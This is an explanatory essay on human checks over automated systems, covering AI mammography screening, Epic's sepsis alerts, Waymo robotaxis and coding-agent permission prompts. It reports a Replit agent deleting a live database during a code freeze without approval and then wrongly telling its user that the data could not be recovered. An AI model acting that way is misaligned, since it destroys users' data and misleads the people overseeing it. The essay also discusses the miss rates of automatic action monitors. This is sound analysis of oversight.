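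Finding more cancers can also lead to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Some of these, especially the low-grade ones, might never have harmed the women who had them, even if left untreated.

The breakdown by score explains how the program could drop so many second readings.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
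|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If a second radiologist had doubled the number of cancers found among women with scores of 1 to 7, the program would have detected six more in 30,464 extra readings. An extra reading is much more likely to find a cancer in an examination with a score of 10, where one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis.

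The table counts only the cancers that radiologists found. If the software gave a low score to a woman with cancer and the single reader then missed it, the table counts her as healthy. Readers also knew the score, so a low one could have made them look less carefully. Finding these missed cancers requires following the women after screening.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. Interval cancers are the closest thing in screening to missed cases, but not all of them were missed, because some tumors grow after the examination. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

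The trial's main question was whether the AI arrangement would increase these cancers. Its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as a rate no more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the result for all 105,934 women:

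- With AI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (1.23–1.92).
- With two radiologists and no AI, there were 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15).
- The ratio was 0.88 (0.65–1.18).

The trial narrowly met its goal. The data are consistent with anything from a decrease of about a third to an 18% increase, and the limit was a 20% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% figure is the trial's best estimate, but the trial doesn't establish that there was any reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison only as descriptive.

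There is firmer evidence that screening with AI caught a larger share of the cancers. Sensitivity, the proportion of women with cancer whom screening identified, was 80.5% (76.4–84.2) with AI and 73.8% (68.9–78.3) without it. Specificity, the proportion of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

### Which part of the arrangement helped

MASAI shows the effect of AI and radiologists working together in one screening program. Radiologists read far fewer examinations, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms, while interval cancers did not increase beyond the limit set in advance. This is much better evidence than most uses of AI have.

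The trial doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were found because the right cases went to a second reader. The AI also gave radiologists a risk score for each examination and marked where to look. The marks alone might explain the extra cancers, in which case giving them to two readers for every examination might find still more. Separating the effects would take more trial groups, such as one in which the score determined the number of readers but nobody saw the score or the marks.

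Lång and colleagues combined the elements deliberately because they expected a high score to make radiologists more suspicious and a low one to make them less so, and they wanted to use that bias. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations should reduce false alarms, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring ones should reduce misses. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's results from its radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read every examination and that a high AI score sent the case to a consensus discussion even if neither had flagged it. This design protects the readers' independence but does not reduce the number of initial readings.

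The result may also depend on local practice. A single clinic read all the examinations, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. When two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is standard in that region. In Norway, the two readers work independently. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a randomized trial of AI with radiologists there.

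A software update can change the routing too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but it also means a different set of women would get a second reader. Even with the software unchanged, the share of high scores can differ from the plan. The developer had calibrated the scores so that each would go to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of examinations in the trial received a 10. A program that sets its staffing by the planned share could have too many or too few second readers.

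### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

A trial of a good system can't show much about how people respond to its errors, because it makes too few. Researchers can run experiments that include wrong suggestions on purpose. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI findings and once without. On some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. The table gives the number of readings in which the readers rated these scans as unremarkable.

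| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the wrong AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Without AI, the three groups did about equally well on these scans, and experience mattered only when the AI was wrong. An organization that chose its reviewers by testing them without the AI would have missed this difference. With so few readers, the exact percentages are uncertain, and the change in the middle group amounts to four readings.

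A reviewer can also read an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images accompanied by AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When residents chose the correct diagnostic category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. Checking only whether reviewers read the image correctly would miss these errors.

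It is less clear what reduces the problem. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms. Neither this nor previous experience with such tools made a significant difference to their errors, though a pilot could easily miss a modest effect.

Lång and colleagues take MASAI's unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that showing radiologists the AI's results did not introduce a harmful bias. That is reasonable for wrongly high scores, which would lead to unnecessary recalls, but the later result was needed to assess wrongly low scores, which would lead to interval cancers. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow over time if studies show the AI to be safe. Automation bias is a concern in military judgments too, where it can be much harder to find out afterward who was right.

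### Too many weak alerts: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leaves much less time for review than breast screening does. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital-records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts the medical team when the score passes a threshold. A clinician then serves as the human gate and has to decide whether to act.

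Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted it. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all patients. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%.

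Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the paper's finding that 12% of alerts were right. Staff would have had to assess about 6,900 patients to find about 840 with sepsis, most of whom clinicians had already recognized. Patients whom the model caught and clinicians had missed made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues concluded that the alerts caused a great deal of *alert fatigue*, in which staff who see too many false alarms stop giving each one proper attention.

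An alert can be useful even when few of the cases it flags are real. In MASAI, 7% of the examinations with the top score led to a cancer diagnosis, lower than Epic's 12%. But reading those images was already the radiologists' job, and the AI saved them nearly 37,000 other readings, whereas sepsis alerts added work for staff who were already caring for patients. The top-scoring examinations, which got a second reader, contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Screening examinations are also scheduled, so radiologists don't face the sudden surges in review requests that robotaxi operators do.

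Part of the disagreement over Epic's model was about what it should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also did not work as well when used at other hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with fixed weights, so it did not adapt to each hospital's patients. Studies often measure such models by the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan result was 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results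 from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside evaluations.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it on their own records. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure and beat the first version at every site. The real improvement may be somewhat smaller, because the new alerts were already live and could have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the study used to identify sepsis.

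False alarms are still a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, alerts were correct for 13% to 26% of the patients flagged. To catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours means fewer alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

No single threshold worked everywhere. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients before it can choose a threshold or estimate how many staff it will need to handle the alerts.

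Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. Ignoring an unreliable score is sensible, but someone still needs to check these patients for sepsis without it.

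According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

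## Robotaxis: when every vehicle asks for help at once

Driverless taxis send questions to human staff whenever their software is unsure, and the operator can only estimate how many questions will arrive in a given hour. On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Most of the city's robotaxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They could cross intersections with failed traffic lights on their own and did so thousands of times that day. But the software sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and that evening the requests arrived so fast that cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

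### The operational design domain and its edge

The driving industry's version of validated limits is the *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system may operate. In December 2022, for example, Waymo asked California for permission to run a commercial service throughout San Francisco, at all hours, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph and with no limit on fleet size. According to SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), an objection from the city's transport agency, the request covered more than 95% of the city's road miles.

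Inside this domain, nobody has to be ready to take the wheel. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At that level, the software does all the driving within specified areas or conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails. When a car reaches the edge of what its software can handle, three things should happen:

1. The software detects the problem. A boundary on a map is easy to check, but the software has to judge from sensor data whether a road is flooded.
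2. If the software is unsure, it sends a question to a remote worker. This is *remote assistance*: the worker supplies information or advice, and the software goes on driving.
3. If the car can't continue, it stops, preferably out of the way of traffic, until help arrives.

Detecting a problem doesn't help if the software then does the wrong thing. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because, on faster roads, a car could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, slow down and drive in anyway. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), warns that this could lead to loss of control.

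Remote assistance is a gate, but the software being checked also decides which cases reach it. A remote worker normally sees a difficult intersection only if the robotaxi sends a request, whereas Citigroup's trader did not control whether the order system produced a warning.

### The evening of 20 December

The power failure began with a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E and affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first public account, says the company introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages.

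Most of the times below come from Waymo's fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The exchanges with the press and the mayor come from a San Francisco Chronicle report, which Mass Transit reprinted as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights fail; cars cross dark intersections without notable problems |
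| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park cars or call them back |
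| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

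These figures are easy to misread. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were there. It seems to have counted stops as vehicles, about two per vehicle on average. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behavior, and that it can't always tell afterward whether a car needed help. The 7,000 crossings may include some by cars that waited a long time for permission. Waymo's accounts don't give the number of confirmation requests, which would show how large the surge was.

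Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Emergency staff had trouble reporting the blocked roads through Waymo's hotline for first responders, which was supposed to help when a car got stuck. Dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

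### How independent requests become simultaneous

On an ordinary day, a small team can handle a large fleet because the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. A delivery van blocks one street and a fallen branch blocks another, so requests for help arrive at different times. But a power failure changes conditions for every car in the area, and the requests arrive at the same time.

Suppose ten agents support 800 cars, each car needs one answer an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can give 1,200 answers an hour, 50% more than the cars need. If the requests are independent, about 67 arrive in a typical five minutes. They exceed the agents' five-minute capacity of 100 only about once every two months, and the backlog then clears within minutes.

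Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would need about 9,000 answers an hour. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, but at a very high number. With every agent busy,

share of cars stopped = 1 − (hours of driving between requests × answers per hour ÷ number of cars)

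which here is 1 − (1/12 × 1,200 ÷ 800), or 87.5%. Each car drives for 5 minutes and then stands still for 35, so at any moment about 700 of the 800 cars are stopped.

Doubling the staff to twenty agents would still leave about 600 cars standing. Keeping up would take more than 70 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the cars needed to ask for help only a tenth as often, the original ten agents would be enough.

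Growth can hide this weakness. As a fleet gets larger, independent requests vary less relative to their average, so an operator can keep proportionally less spare capacity and still answer promptly on ordinary days. But the surge from a shared event grows with the fleet. Tests of one car at one dark intersection can't reveal the problem either. Waymo's software could handle each intersection, and the overload appeared only when hundreds of cars met such intersections at the same time.

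Robotaxis share cellular networks as well as remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, but having more agents on duty would not shorten the wait for a car that has lost its connection.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the road-safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Both spoke to Reuters for an article that Cyprus Mail published as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman's proposal goes further because an earthquake could cut power, disrupt communications and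 block roads, and extra agents would solve only part of that.

### When stopping makes things worse

Stopping is a sensible fallback for a single car because the passengers are safe, other drivers can usually get past, and a short wait does little harm. When hundreds of cars stop, they delay everyone else, including people waiting for an ambulance. Each additional stopped car also does more harm than the one before, because it blocks some of the space that traffic was using to get around the others.

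A stopped car can wait for help only as long as its battery lasts. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Once the battery is dead, answering the car's request is no longer enough to get it moving, and someone has to reach it through traffic that it has made worse.

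A robotaxi can be right to stop and still cause a traffic jam. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic. Waymo had issued its flood recall six months earlier because its cars might fail to stop for deep water. Faster answers from staff would not have made the flooded streets passable.

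Better fallbacks include parking at the curb and leaving the area. Waymo used both on 20 December, but they work best before the streets fill up. By the time Waymo suspended rides, requests for help had been far above normal for almost an hour, and its chief executive told the mayor that congestion sometimes made pulling over the best option. An operator therefore has to decide when to withdraw the whole fleet, as well as what each car should do when it gets stuck.

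### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to address the surge. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout. This gives cars there more information, so they send fewer requests about dead lights. At the March hearing, the company described more training for its hotline dispatchers and a system for triaging problems.

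Marking a region is a much better use of gate capacity than hiring alone. One decision about the blackout replaces many nearly identical confirmations, but it also removes some human checks, including any that would have caught a mistake. During the outage, for instance, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, where following the rules for an ordinary four-way stop could be dangerous.

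The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a later recall, in November 2026, that followed a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Nothing connects that collision to the blackout setting, but a confirmation request could be worth the delay when a car loses sight of the officer directing it.

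Outsiders can't yet judge whether Waymo has enough staff for another emergency. At the hearing, its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to vehicles, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when capacity would increase. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one of them also wouldn't commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software. Such a connection would be a guardrail that keeps cars away from a fire without anyone answering a question about each car.

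### School buses: a mistake without a request

During the outage, cars sent too many requests for help, but in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars also made a mistake that led to no request at all, as far as the regulator's documents show. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm from its side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September and halted. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

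NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, the software could classify a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and move the car on to clear the way. The obstruction rule was older than the update and had not caused this behavior before.

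The report describes a decision the software made by itself and doesn't mention remote assistance. The software recognized that it should yield, but then treated the situation as one it could resolve by driving on. More remote agents would have made no difference, because a gate that triggers only when the software is uncertain can't catch errors it makes without registering uncertainty.

A guardrail against passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out could have caught this fault, at least when the software recognized the signals. Waymo's fix moved in that direction by stopping the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still. The company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and announced a recall of 3,067 systems in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

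The remedy did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of a January 2026 violation in Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

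Here the gate led a car that had correctly stopped to commit a violation, when waiting for the bus to leave would have done little harm. Human drivers made the same mistake, as five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo car. But a remote worker's error rate matters more when the car's first response is the safe one, because the worker can then only save time or cause harm. One remedy would be to require stronger evidence for "go" than for "stay", such as a second worker's agreement, but that would take more of the capacity that ran out in San Francisco.

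In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. These later incidents show that the remedy was incomplete, but their number alone doesn't show that the cars got worse, since schools and investigators were watching more closely by then. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

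### Narrowing the domain instead

Austin's school district had asked for a simpler limit after documenting 19 violations. It wanted Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. NHTSA asked Waymo about this request in November 2025 (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request, saying its recent software fixes had improved safety enough (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

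A time limit would have removed many useful trips to prevent a small number of violations. But it would have needed only a clock, whereas the software fix and the remote worker both had to interpret the scene correctly. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., while a bus was picking up students, so the limit would have kept that car off the road.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 systems for that fault in June, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). After the ban, the company halted freeway driving throughout the US while it worked on a further remedy. The ban protects road crews even if the software fails to recognize a construction zone, but it also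 rules out freeway trips that would have passed no construction.

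## Software agents: permission limits and approval prompts

California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because freeways are easy to find on a map. The reach of an AI agent that writes software or manages a database is harder to see because it depends on which tools, files and passwords people have given the agent. Developers limit such agents mainly by confining them to a restricted environment and requiring them to ask the user before taking certain actions. In July 2025, an agent on the coding service Replit deleted a customer's live database, which it could access and change without the user's approval.

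### How an agent acts through tools

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format, for example to run a command or change a file. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Every such *tool call* goes through the surrounding program, so developers put most of the limits there or just beyond it:

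- The choice of tools. An agent with no email tool can't send email, unless it also has a command line, which can do almost anything the user's own account can.
- Files and networks. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that blocks access to everything outside it. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).
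- Spending and rates. A cap on money or on requests per hour limits the total damage from many small actions, as in the nested limits of Huang and Zhou.
- Approval. The surrounding program holds a tool call until someone agrees to it.

Sandboxes and approval work together. OpenAI describes the sandbox as the boundary and the approval policy as the rule for when Codex must ask for approval, such as before acting outside that boundary.

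Requiring approval before an action can prevent irreversible harm, but the agent has to wait for every answer. Review afterward avoids this delay and suits reversible actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent edits project files without approval because developers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes later. Under escalation, the agent works alone until an automatic check detects a risk and alerts a person. This takes the least human time but fails whenever the check misses the danger, much as Waymo's software passed a school bus without requesting human input.

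### The Replit deletion

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app this way. In a post on 18 July 2025, reproduced by SFist (2025), he wrote that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. He had given clear instructions, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the agent did not ask for confirmation first.

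The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Lemkin had no technical means of enforcing it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent that could change test data could also delete live records. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later complained that Replit offered no planning-only mode, so the agent could make destructive changes even while a user was only discussing ideas.

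The extent of the loss is less clear. CodeConductor, which sells a competing product, says the deletion affected records on more than 1,200 executives and organizations. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and that a customer could restore a whole project with one click. The agent had told Lemkin otherwise, and The Stack criticized him for believing it. SaaStr attributes the agent's error to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

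The shared database is a better explanation than panic for how the deletion was possible, whatever made the model issue the command. The panic explanation came from the agent's own output, and many reports repeated it as the cause. But a model's account of its own mistake is more generated text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit's changes addressed what the agent could reach:

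- It separated the development database from the production database, first in a test version for new apps and then for all users.
- It announced staging environments, where developers can try a change under realistic conditions before releasing it.
- It promoted a system of checkpoints that save the state of a project, so that users can return to an earlier one (Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*).

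If the development and production databases are separate, an agent that ignores or misreads a freeze can issue the same command and delete only development data. This separation is an enforced limit, so it protects production data without relying on the model to understand and follow an instruction, even one as clear as Lemkin's.

Separating development from production doesn't remove the danger entirely, because a harmful change can still reach production when work is transferred from development. That transfer is a good place for a gate. If the gate fails, the fallback is to restore a checkpoint, but this can't recall a payment or an email, and it may lose data that customers have entered since. Separation also depends on correct configuration. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached real systems through misconfigured test boundaries.

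### How often people approve

Most of the data on approval prompts comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both benefit commercially if their agents can work longer without interruption.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97%.

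Planting a dangerous command among approval prompts can show whether people review the prompts or approve them by reflex. Anthropic did this in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic screening, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

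Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer protecting a real database might read more carefully than a paid tester in an artificial environment, because the developer has more to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and that would normally make people more careful.

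Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Some of these rules allow any command that starts Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, such a rule is nearly the same as approving everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same rule in a sizable minority of its own staff's configurations.

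Outside researchers report similar habits in smaller samples. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

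Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows any code in the file to run, and reading the prompt more carefully would not show the user what that code does.

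### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because the agent needs no permission for actions that can't reach anything outside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code, but notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

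OpenAI adds a second step. When Codex wants to leave the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether it may, and if the answer is no, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
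| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route after denial | 4 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, roughly the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports. The sandbox had already made most approvals unnecessary, 9,280 of them, without anyone judging whether an action was wise.

Claude Code's auto mode is more elaborate. As Anthropic first described it, a tool call goes through these steps:

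1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks an action, a slower check examines it again and may release it.
4. If the slower check also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and tries something safer.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

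The checks read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could influence the decision by, for example, asserting that the user had already agreed. The drawback is that if the agent proposes to delete a job that the user never named, the checks can't determine whether it looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

Auto mode is a gate because a model evaluates each case and can make mistakes. Anthropic says the system is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but even in this strictest category, a model has to detect that a command would do so.

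Both companies have published error rates:

| Test | False stops | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter only, real actions | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both checks, real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code, both checks, synthetic data theft | – | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands shown to testers | – | 11% |
| Codex, real requests | 0.9% | – |
| Codex, synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | – | 9.7% |

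The first two rows show a trade-off between convenience and safety. Used alone, the fast filter would stop about one sound action in 12. Adding the second check reduces that to one in 250, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% figure comes from 52 real cases, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of real requests that its reviewer turned down, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

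In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

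This weakness matters most when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the goal was clear but its scope or risk was not. Among 253 actions that would change something, the system missed 81% of those it should have stopped. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so ordinary use should produce a lower miss rate. But people in a hurry do write vague requests, and a test made up of obviously dangerous commands, like the one Anthropic gave its paid testers, is little help in judging how the system handles them.

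Anthropic has since strengthened the system, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks that the research company Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to how risky the work was, so the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

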